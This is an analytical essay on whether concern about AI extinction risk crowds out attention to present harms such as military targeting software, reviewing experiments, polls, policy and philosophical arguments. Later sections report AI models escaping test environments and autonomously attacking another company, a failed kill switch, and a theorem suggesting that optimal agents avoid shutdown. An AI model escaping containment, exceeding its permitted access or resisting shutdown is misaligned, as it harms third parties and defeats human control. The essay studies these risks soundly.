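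Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found that as people in the United States, Italy and China paid more attention to COVID-19, they paid less to climate change but did not worry about it less. According to *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, Twitter users discussed climate change less in 2021 even though traditional media covered it more.

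An experiment that measures only worry could therefore find no distraction even while journalists and voters were turning to another subject. The pandemic studies are not a close parallel to the dispute over AI, because COVID-19 was an immediate danger that took attention from climate change, a partly future one, whereas critics of AI coverage fear that future dangers will take attention from present ones. People whose relatives were dying also had obvious reasons to stop tweeting about the climate, and a headline about superintelligence doesn't give readers a comparable reason to stop discussing present harms.

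### Three experiments with headlines

The most direct test of the distraction hypothesis is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 different participants. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans in June. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them after seeing the results.

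In each study, one group read five headlines and opening texts about existential risks, a second read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated statements about what AI might do. The "capability" question combined how likely AI was to cause a problem with whether it could. Hoes and Gilardi came to think this question mixed different things, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In Study 3 they asked all three questions.

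The table compares people who read the existential headlines with the control group. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted p-values account for the number of hypotheses, because Study 2 had 27, and one or two unadjusted p-values would probably fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
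|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability: existential risks | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability: existential risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability: immediate risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability: immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability: immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
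| Likelihood: immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood: immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact: immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact: immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines clearly made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven estimates for immediate risks are positive, though only the one from Study 1 is convincing after adjustment. If reading about extinction made people dismiss bias and job losses, most of these estimates should be negative.

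The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate risks in Study 2. Its p-value of 0.051 is so close to the threshold that missing it is a poor reason to ignore the fall. A better reason is that Study 3, a larger study designed partly to replicate Study 2, found a small rise instead. The published p-value for that rise implies a margin of error from about −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a fall as large as 0.42 unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

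The two studies also differed in ways that might matter. Half of Study 2's participants were British, and each participant rated one statement of each kind, while those in Study 3 rated all of them. In Study 2, the same headlines made immediate risks seem more likely but less significant. People who had just read about the end of humanity may have thought losing a job was minor by comparison, without caring less about it.

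Some accounts of the study claim more than its data support. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says respondents were much more worried about present risks. Respondents did rate immediate risks as more likely, and AI as more capable of causing them, but they rated the impact of the two kinds about equally, and people can worry more about the less likely of two risks. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* also overstates the findings when it concludes that existential headlines seem to "clearly increase" concern about immediate risks, which only Study 1 supports. Hoes was more careful, telling the university that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

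Reading five headlines once is also very different from living through the spring of 2023, when warnings appeared for weeks and famous people repeated them. Repetition might reduce concern that a single exposure leaves unchanged, or it might make people more alert to everything about AI. Using ChatGPT to rewrite the headlines gave the researchers more control, but the results may have been milder than a tabloid front page.

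The ratings also don't measure what participants would read, pay for or vote on. The earlier studies included outcomes closer to behaviour, such as signing a petition for responsible AI development. They also asked about the importance of other societal issues, which could test the suggestion by Richards and colleagues that talk of extinction takes attention from problems outside AI. But the published article concentrates on the three kinds of rating.

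The immediate harms the article names are bias, misinformation, deepfake pornography, job losses and ethical problems. None of them is military, so the results are weak evidence about software that proposes targets. Most people can imagine losing a job, but many may never have heard of Maven, so their concern about it may already be too low to fall much.

### Longer exposure and weaker effects on policy

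Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied the effect of stronger warnings. They surveyed 89 people before and after a March 2026 talk and debate at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Afterwards, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%. Among newcomers to the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered them.

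The audience chose to attend and there was no control group, but the result suggests that a few hours of argument can change newcomers' views substantially. The surveys covered the probability of catastrophe, people's confidence in their estimates, and whether existential risk should be a global priority. A few more questions about deepfakes, wrongful arrests and military targeting would have made the event a useful test of whether concern about future risks crowds out concern about present harms, too.

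Worry about AI doesn't necessarily lead people to demand government action. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who gave people forecasts that transformative AI would arrive at dates from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more worried about their jobs but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets. If the same holds for extinction risk, headlines about it could raise concern without taking political support away from other issues.

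Some campaigners think existential risk is a poor way to win support. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that communication centred on it has not produced sustained mobilisation. They work for campaign and policy organisations, so they have practical experience of the problem and also a strategy to recommend.

Others combine the subjects. In July and August 2026 the consultancy Engagious ran focus groups in which liberal and conservative Americans reacted to messages about AI moment by moment. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the argument for safety rules that worked with all the groups began with current problems, including jobs, privacy and harm to children but not war. It then moved to an AI model that had escaped its test environment, and finally to future catastrophes.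 Focus groups are too small to show how the public would react. But a campaign that follows this advice will spend part of its money publicising present harms, which is hard to reconcile with the simple view that concern about future risks crowds them out.

### The argument, premise by premise

The distraction hypothesis is often a slogan, which makes it hard to test. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed it from articles and interviews as a formal argument. Its first premise is that discussion of existential risk has four effects:

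1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. It lets technology executives dominate debates on policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
4. It leads politicians to concentrate their legislative proposals on future AI.

The second premise is that if the discussion has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Swoboda and colleagues reject both. For each effect they ask whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. (Risto Uuk, one of the seven philosophers and social scientists who wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.)

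Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this growth than alarm about future risks, and it explains the alarm as well. Money could also pay for work on present harms. These points are persuasive, but a lack of evidence that the alarm attracted investors doesn't prove that it attracted none.

Swoboda and colleagues attribute executives' prominence in debates on AI policy to the power and money the executives already had. They add that industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down their risks rather than exaggerated them. In their view, talk of existential risk strengthens the case for regulating AI now, so an executive who wanted to avoid regulation would be taking a chance by encouraging such talk.

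Their evidence on how companies steer discussion is thinner. In one example, Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate images from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company withdrew the feature for more testing. Google was responding to a scandal it could not ignore, so this is weak evidence of which subjects it raises when it has a choice. In another example, OpenAI whistleblowers complained that the company's agreements kept employees from warning regulators about risks. This suggests that a company may prefer silence about every kind of risk, but such a company could still use talk of future risks to steer public discussion.

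The paper's evidence about the effect on politicians comes mostly from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. This counts against the idea that fear of catastrophe had taken over lawmaking. But counting signatures and vetoes leaves out the time legislators spent debating and passing the vetoed bill, and critics care about how legislators spend that time.

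Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise, arguing that attention and resources are not always zero-sum and that rules for present systems may also reduce future risks. They accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, a developer could spend money on removing biased and abusive text from a model's training data, and someone who fears a loss of control might think that this does nothing to prevent it. They still conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported.

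That seems right for the argument as they reconstruct it, but critics could drop all four effects and still believe that concern about existential risk distracts from present harms. Richards and colleagues, for instance, rely on the limited time of researchers and legislators, which would be a problem even if companies never mentioned extinction. Critics also need only one way for concern about existential risk to cause neglect of present harms, whereas the reconstructed premise requires all four.

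The paper also summarises a 2023 Nature editorial, according to which stories about all-powerful AI encourage countries to race to build it, raising the risk of conflict involving new military technology. If that is right, talk of future AI would make military harm worse even if the press covered every targeting system thoroughly, and counting news stories would not detect the effect.

### Why growth cannot rule out crowding out

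The conclusion that present harms have not lost attention rests largely on before-and-after evidence from 2023. Swoboda and colleagues cite indicators covering policy, Google searches, Twitter followers and grants. Someone who works in AI governance and is closer to the existential-risk side compiled them late that year.

Most of these indicators moved in the opposite direction from what the distraction hypothesis predicts. President Biden's executive order on AI, announced in October 2023, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, even though it came only months after that spring's warnings of extinction. Several well-known critics of AI companies gained Twitter followers faster during and after the spring than before. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna works, $1 million over three years. In August 2023 it gave the institute $1.1 million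 over two years, which raised the yearly amount from about $333,000 to $550,000.

These figures make a collapse in support for work on present harms very unlikely, but they don't rule out some loss, because nobody knows what would have happened without the warnings. Interest in almost everything about AI grew after the release of ChatGPT. The institute's funding rose to $550,000 a year. Without the talk of extinction, it might have been $700,000, or only $400,000 if the alarm made foundations more generous towards the whole field.

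Attention to existential risk may have crowded out some interest in copyright even though searches for "copyright" grew. Those searches rose by 1.3 standard deviations (a measure of how much searches usually vary) after existential risk became prominent. But a simple statistical model that accounted for general interest in AI estimated that each increase of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk reduced searches for copyright by 0.3 standard deviations. The model showed no clear effect for most other subjects and a positive effect for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software.

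Lethal autonomous weapons were the only military harm in the search data. Searches for them fell by half a standard deviation, while searches for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and copyright all rose. The model couldn't distinguish the effect of interest in existential risk on these searches from zero. It also depends on the unlikely assumption that no other hidden event, such as a war or a campaign, moved several kinds of search at once. The decline is a reason to collect better data on military AI, but it isn't a sign that interest in extinction displaced interest in autonomous weapons.

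Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising AI hype, changed his mind about whether concern about future risks distracts from present harms before the experiments appeared. In a post quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, he distinguishes distraction of individuals from distraction of the coalitions that lobby for policy. He thinks neither has happened, and that both camps have benefited from each other since Biden's order despite being unwilling to work together.

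The blog post alleges harm in the opposite direction, arguing that disputes over AI ethics have made the word "safety" so unpopular with the Trump administration and in Congress that people worried about extinction struggle to get a hearing. It offers no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible and doesn't depend on limited attention, since one cause can damage another by making its vocabulary partisan.

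The largest gap in the evidence is still about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, says that Hoes and Gilardi's result weighs against a simple crowding-out effect in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts their result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Both could be right, because officials may choose a summit's topics without considering what the public worries about.

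### What people say they worry about

Extinction can look like a leading public fear or a minor one, depending on the poll question. In a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Americans said AI could threaten humanity, which Fortune reported under the headline *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat* (Meyer, 2023). Respondents only had to think the threat was possible to agree. Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely it was within ten years, and their participants rated existential risks well below immediate ones. A person who thinks AI might destroy humanity in 2050 could say yes to the first question and give a low likelihood in answer to the second.

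In a more detailed American survey from October 2025, participants rated 16 concerns. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control scored well above the other 13, which scored about the same as one another. The questionnaire described authoritarian control as, for example, using AI to monitor people and punish them for their behaviour. Clearer Thinking, which ran the survey, built its list from concerns it found online and from its own experience. This favours subjects that people already discuss in public, which are unlikely to include secret systems.

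In the same survey, 55% of respondents were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, but only 2.4% worried more about themselves than about society. The place a question mentions can matter just as much. In June 2020, Evensen and colleagues asked Britons whether COVID-19 or climate change was the bigger threat. COVID-19 led by one percentage point when the question was about the United Kingdom, but climate change led by 22 points when it was about the world. A poll that asks Americans about the dangers of AI to their own families will probably understate their concern about an American strike abroad.

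Broader questions are even less informative. *The guarded engagement loop*, a 2026 article, cites surveys in which many Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. People who fear superintelligence, people who fear for their jobs and people who have read about the school in Minab would all give that same answer.

Measuring opinion on military AI takes more specific wording. A question about "killer robots" is about autonomous weapons and invites people to picture a film. To find out what people think of a system like Maven, a pollster would have to describe software that proposes targets and an officer who approves them. It would also help to tell some respondents, chosen at random, that the officer takes 20 seconds and the rest that the officer takes 20 minutes. If the answers hardly differed, the officer's presence would be reassuring people regardless of how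 much checking the officer did.

### How to detect crowding out

An experiment with newspapers could directly measure whether coverage of future AI risks displaces coverage of present harms. A news agency that supplies, say, 100 local newspapers would offer each one a finished article on a future AI risk in some weeks, chosen at random for each newspaper. In the other weeks, it would offer an equally long article on an unrelated topic, such as housing. Researchers would then count the stories on present AI harms that each newspaper publishes each week, with stories on military AI counted separately.

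The housing article serves as a comparison because any extra article takes up space. If newspapers publish 4 stories on present harms in weeks with the housing article and 3.6 in weeks with the article on future risk, the article on future risk displaces 0.4 more stories than an ordinary article does. If they publish 4.3 in the weeks with the article on future risk, that article leads editors to run more stories on present harms. Both kinds of week fall in the same period, so a general boom in AI news can't explain the difference, whereas it could in 2023.

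Military AI would be much harder to study because stories about it are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall, from 4 stories a week to 3.2, the researchers would need about 90 weekly counts with each kind of article, which 100 newspapers could supply in two weeks. If a typical newspaper runs one story on military AI every ten weeks, detecting a 20% fall would take about 3,500 counts with each kind, or some 70 weeks. These estimates assume that newspapers act independently, but a single strike can put the subject in all of them, so the real experiment would have to be larger still.

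A similar design could work in a legislature. Schiff and Schiff sent information on AI to state legislative offices at random and recorded who clicked. Researchers could offer briefings on existential risk, on present harms or on a subject outside AI, and record how many minutes each legislator spent on each subject at later hearings. A legislator with five minutes for questions has to choose between subjects, so competition should be easier to see at a hearing than in a survey where people can rate everything as important.

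The 7,300 American state offices that make a large experiment possible don't oversee the armed forces. Congress does, but it has only 535 voting members, of whom a few dozen question witnesses on military AI in a given year. A randomized experiment on those few dozen would probably detect only a very large effect. Researchers could get more cases by running the same experiment in the defence committees of several parliaments, with the same briefings and the same rules for classifying questions. They would also need the committees' permission to record how long closed sessions spend on each subject, without learning what anyone said, because a member who has stopped asking about targeting in public may still be asking in private.

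## How much attention each kind of risk deserves

Critics need a standard for how much attention each risk should get before they can call one neglected. Even if an experiment with newspapers found that warnings about superintelligence push out stories about targeting software, an editor could reply that the warnings were the better stories. At least four standards are plausible, and they can rank the same two risks in opposite orders.

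### Four standards

One way to judge how much attention an AI system's risks deserve is by the harm it has done so far. This standard gives no weight to risks from a system that hasn't harmed anyone yet, even a targeting system that an army will start using tomorrow.

Attention can also be divided according to expected future harm, which is probability multiplied by severity. This allows people to prepare, but many of the probabilities are guesses. For extinction, the guess is multiplied by eight billion lives, so a small error in it changes the result greatly.

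Attention could also go wherever it would change the most. A terrible problem would then deserve few hearings if hearings can't help, and the first hour of questions on a subject would usually be worth more than the tenth. At the House hearing in May 2026, Sara Jacobs spent about five minutes on harm from targeting software. Five more minutes on that subject would probably have taught the public more than another five on red tape.

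The fourth standard is duty. A government uses force in its citizens' name and with their money, so it owes them enough information to approve or object. If tests proved that targeting software halved civilian deaths, concern about harm would justify less attention to it, but citizens would still have a right to know whom it marks as targets and how carefully officers check its results.

The numbers in this example are invented. An army's targeting software has contributed to 200 wrongful deaths and will contribute to 1,000 more over the next ten years if nothing changes. No AI system has yet escaped human control and killed anyone, but there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that one will kill a billion people in the same ten years, which makes 100,000 expected deaths. A year of hearings and investigative reporting would prevent 30% of the future deaths from the targeting software, or 300 deaths.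 The same effort devoted to the future system would lower the chance of disaster by 0.1%, from 1 in 10,000 to 0.999 in 10,000, which would prevent 100 expected deaths.

| Standard | Targeting software | Future system | Higher priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm so far | 200 deaths | No deaths | Targeting software |
| Expected future harm | 1,000 deaths | 100,000 deaths | Future system |
| Deaths that scrutiny would prevent | 300 | 100 | Targeting software |
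| What the government owes its citizens | An account of the people it killed | Reasonable protection from a danger that others created | Targeting software |

The future system ranks first by expected harm if the chance of disaster is above one in a million. It would also rank first by deaths prevented if scrutiny lowered that chance by more than 0.3% of its value. Nobody can measure a hearing's effect on the chance of extinction that precisely, so two people who agree on everything known about both systems could still disagree about which deserves the next hearing.

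### The case for present systems

In June 2023 *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes its main charges to attack them. Nature's editors called talk of existential risk "fearmongering" and compared it to a magician's sleight of hand. They thought the image of an all-powerful machine helped technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

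A better argument for attention to AI already in use is that its failures can be investigated. After a wrongful arrest or a mistaken strike, a committee can examine records and question witnesses and engineers, and what it learns can prevent another. It can't do this for a superintelligence, because none exists. The argument that companies benefit from warnings about future AI is weaker, because a company can profit from a true warning.

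*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a response to the extinction statement, argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. It said that if the signatories really believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once.

Work on present systems may also be the best preparation for future ones. Richards and colleagues point out that AI could help to kill millions of people without being superintelligent, for example if a flawed program controlled nuclear weapons. A government that investigates today's mistakes will be better at investigating larger ones. Eight months after the Minab school strike, the Pentagon had not published its findings, which is a bad sign for how it would handle an accident with a much more capable system.

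In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) make a similar case about military AI. They argue that policy has been dominated by the fear that foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, will help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They say this fear has hidden how armed forces already use AI for intelligence, surveillance and finding targets.

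Their best example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological data. Almost no model passed the threshold at the time, so in practice the requirement exempted the foundation models that armed forces were using. Like the Bletchley summit, it also left out small programs trained only to find vehicles, even if many strikes relied on them. The size of a training run is a poor measure of danger if the danger comes from how an army uses the model.

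Khlaaf and colleagues also describe a way in which civilian data could help an enemy choose targets:

1. A company trains a model on personal information collected from websites or bought from data brokers.
2. An enemy extracts some of that information by questioning the finished model, without needing the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.
3. The enemy uses the information to identify and locate people it wants to watch or attack.

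If this is right, keeping the weights secret gives little protection. Khlaaf and colleagues want policymakers to consider removing personal data from training and keeping commercial models out of military systems. They also want traceability, meaning a record of the data and labour behind each military model, because someone could tamper with either to plant a hidden fault.

Khlaaf and colleagues found a real gap in the reporting rule, but they offer no count to support their claim that discussion "overwhelmingly" concerned weapons of mass destruction. The White House also published a separate memorandum on AI in national security that same month, so officials had not forgotten the subject. The route from a chatbot's training data to a target list was mostly a prediction. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that Gospel and Lavender are not foundation models, and several of their examples of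 foundation models in targeting were proposals or sales pitches. One was a suggestion that images from OpenAI's picture generator could help Pentagon computers recognise things on a battlefield, which need not involve anyone's personal data.

The paper criticises attention to hypothetical risks, but it was partly about a hypothetical risk itself. Its broader warning, that commercial models would be used for targeting, came true almost immediately, when Claude became part of Maven in late 2024.

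### The case for future risks

Price replies to Nature that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. An emergency room accepts many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is much worse. Courts, by contrast, let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. In both cases the burden of proof depends on which mistake is worse. Since wrongly dismissing a risk of extinction could mean losing everything, Price puts the burden on those who want to set the risk aside. Price calls the dismissal by Nature's editors "little short of reckless" because they could not have had the expertise to be certain enough.

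Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, a supplier, had warned that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials objected to a delay. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but its engineers estimated about 1 in 100. For AI that could threaten the species, Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Even at that rate, a danger to all eight billion people would mean 800 expected deaths.

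Challenger is a persuasive example partly because the engineers were right. Few people write about launches that engineers feared but that went well, so a collection of famous disasters makes warnings look more reliable than they are. Price's principle also determines which risks to take seriously but not how many hearings they should get, so one serious hearing a year or fifty might satisfy it. Price wants the same community to study present and future risks together, but doesn't propose how to divide attention between them.

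The principle also supports critics of targeting software. Nobody can reverse a strike on a family's home that was wrongly marked as a militant's, so by Price's reasoning the people who want to strike should bear the burden of proof.

A more distinctive argument for attention to future risks is that people have to act on them before any harm occurs. Reporters and legislators usually act after someone gets hurt. That works tolerably well for wrongful arrests, because an inquiry into one can prevent the next, but no one would survive extinction to investigate it. Urgency also depends on how long the remedy takes, not only on how soon the harm might come, and this is the best answer to the complaint that extinction isn't urgent. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons will have taken 14 years by their 2028 deadline. If a treaty against a danger ten years away took as long, work on it should have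 started four years ago.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for dangerous capabilities, is an example of preparing for a hypothetical risk. OpenAI first published it in December 2023, long before the company's models came close to the framework's highest level, "Critical". A model can reach that level in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A later version required safeguards for such a model during development, even if OpenAI never planned to release it. That requirement was already in place when OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that its Astra model might be Critical.

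### Whether the arguments are strong enough

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher Thorstad argues that existential risk from AI gets more policy interest than the arguments for it justify. Signs of that interest include Britain's 2023 summit, a California bill on the largest models and more than $600 million given to the Future of Life Institute. Thorstad thinks this much concern needs "a correspondingly strong argument", and that one of the two leading arguments isn't strong enough.

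That candidate is the argument that AI systems will seek power. In Joe Carlsmith's version, people will be able to build powerful AI agents by 2070 and will have strong incentives to do so. Safe agents will be much harder to build than agents that look attractive but have goals people don't want. Some agents with unwanted goals will seek power over people, and the problem will grow until humanity permanently loses control.

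Thorstad accepts that power would help an agent achieve most goals. It doesn't follow that the agent will pursue power, let alone enough of it to disempower humanity. Money helps with most human goals too, but many people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about others and the law.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, a 2021 paper, tries to fill this gap with mathematics. In a simplified version of its result, a machine can shut down, which leaves it in one final state, or stay on and choose between two others. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the three states in six ways. In four of them, the machine can reach the highest reward only by staying on, so for most arrangements of rewards the best policy is to avoid shutdown.

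Thorstad replies that this counts possible rewards, not the probability that training will produce a machine with those rewards. Most of the things a person could do to an old lady at a crossing are crimes, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to commit one. The count also depends on how designers describe shutdown. Suppose that shutting down led to a choice of ten harmless states, such as counting different kinds of sheep. Ten of the 12 final states would then follow shutdown, and most arrangements of rewards would favour shutting down. Either designers can remove the danger by adding harmless states, or a clever machine would treat the ten states as much the same, in which case counting states doesn't predict what it will do.

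These are good objections to the theorem as a forecast, but they weaken the case for policy interest less. Failing to prove that a disaster is likely doesn't make it unlikely, and Price would say that even a modest remaining probability deserves serious attention. Thorstad also demands an argument that a wide range of agents would probably seek catastrophic amounts of power, but Carlsmith's argument requires only that some of them would, and a single sufficiently capable agent might be enough.

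Thorstad's evidence about language models is weaker than the objections to the theorem. Asked to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer, GPT-4o refused to give everyone tumours to speed up research, and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer about an imaginary case may differ from what it does while working on a task. Policy interest also has other sources. The California bill addressed mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure, and people could use an obedient AI for either.

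Thorstad's criticism is a problem for Price, who relies on the concern of leading scientists. If those scientists formed their estimates by reading arguments like Carlsmith's, the estimates are not independent evidence that the arguments are sound. This is a reason to distrust confident, high estimates of the probability of doom, but not much of a reason to stop investigating, particularly after what AI systems did in the second half of 2026.

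### How the label "speculative" has aged

Critics call a risk speculative when it has never happened or when they see no good reason to expect it. Several things that had not happened by June 2023 have happened since.

| Event in 2026 | Earlier hypothetical it bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Claude helps to rank targets in Iran | Commercial language models will enter targeting | Whether they make wrongful strikes more or less common |
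| OpenAI models escape a test and attack another company | AI will get out of confinement and attack on its own initiative | Whether it would seek lasting power or resist shutdown |
| OpenAI pauses some training, twice | A leading company will stop training for safety reasons | Whether all companies would stop, for months, and how anyone could check |
| OpenAI models break into Britain's hardest test network | AI can penetrate a hardened network without human help | Whether it could beat active defenders, or would try without instructions |

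In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test of their abilities and reached the open internet. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because it might have material they needed to complete the test. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) described such attacks as a problem "long-feared by some industry observers". Anthropic and Meta disclosed autonomous hacks around the same time, but their models already had internet access, deliberately or by mistake. Those hacks are evidence that AI may attack without being told to, but not that it can escape from a closed test.

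The Hugging Face attack also bears on Thorstad's argument. The models pursued something useful for their task by means their makers didn't want, which is roughly the step from "power would help" to "the agent will pursue it". But they were trying to finish a test, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they tried to gain control over people, so the step to catastrophe remains hypothetical.

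A 2023 essay on Schneier on Security argued that researchers' continued work on AI showed how unrealistic it was to "simply hit pause". But in August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might be Critical.

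On September 20 another research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in its internet filtering, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training again, until October 1. According to TechSpot's headline, a kill switch also failed. That failure is relevant to whether people can stop a model, but it doesn't necessarily mean the model resisted. In its letter, the Future of Life Institute had asked every laboratory to stop for at least six months. OpenAI has now stopped some of its training twice, first for two weeks and then for no more than 11 days, and only after something had gone wrong.

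The December results come from the AI Security Institute, a British government research body. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

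The institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Tests on real software and hardware were less one-sided. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, with none of the "elite" challenges solved. (That the model did better on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests the difficulty labels are rough.)

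The Schneier on Security essay cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought that existential dangers would not arrive suddenly and would leave time to change course. There has been some warning of cybersecurity risks. Axios published *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* in December 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier test network, in 3 of 10 attempts. Eight months later, a model beat the institute's hardest network every time. A company can change course in eight months, but Congress passes only one defence act a year and treaty talks take far longer, so governments could still act too late even if Brooks is right about the warning.

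These events make it misleading to treat everything from a model escaping its test to human extinction as one speculative risk, though none of them makes extinction a present harm. A reporter who calls a risk speculative should say which step has not happened, and check a few months later whether it has.

### Rules that would serve both concerns

Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that addressing AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. Incident reporting is a good example, because people who worry about wrongful strikes and people who worry about escaped models need much the same record: which system was running, what it did, what its users believed and which safeguard failed. The AI Security Institute published a technical incident report after finding troubling behaviour in an exercise that tested seven models in 122 runs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases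 for frontier AI training* includes guidelines for investigating incidents and recommends structured safety documents before any major training run continues, which resembles the traceability that Khlaaf and colleagues want for military models. The American military would first have to start recording which strikes used machine learning.

Human control over the use of force also addresses both concerns, because it protects people from mistaken strikes now and would deny weapons to an AI system that had escaped control. But the person in charge needs time and a clear rule for doubtful cases. OpenAI has adopted such a rule for its own research. When its monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they should pause the activity. An equivalent rule for targeting would cancel a strike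 unless an analyst could confirm the target from up-to-date evidence. Commanders would object that some targets move within minutes, but an exception for those would need limits, or it would soon cover most strikes.

The two sides' priorities conflict over obedience. Much research on future risks aims to make AI do what its operators intend. But if an army intends to strike people on weak evidence, more obedient software will help it do so faster. Critics of military AI therefore want limits on the operators, which even a perfectly controllable model would not provide.

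The two concerns also conflict over secrecy. Someone who fears that a stolen model could be used to attack hospitals or power grids will want companies to guard its weights and say little about how it breaks into networks. Someone investigating a military strike will want outsiders to examine the software involved and publish what they find. Inspectors with security clearances could partly meet both demands, but the public would have to take their word for it, and citizens who are owed an account of how their government uses force may not accept that.

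Money and legislators' time are limited too. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, and none of that spending makes a targeting program more accurate. A bill that applies only above a threshold of computing power will cover the models that worry Price but leave out a small program that finds trucks. Adding that program would involve the Pentagon and the armed services committees, and could keep the bill from passing. A legislator who cares about both risks may have to put one off until next year.
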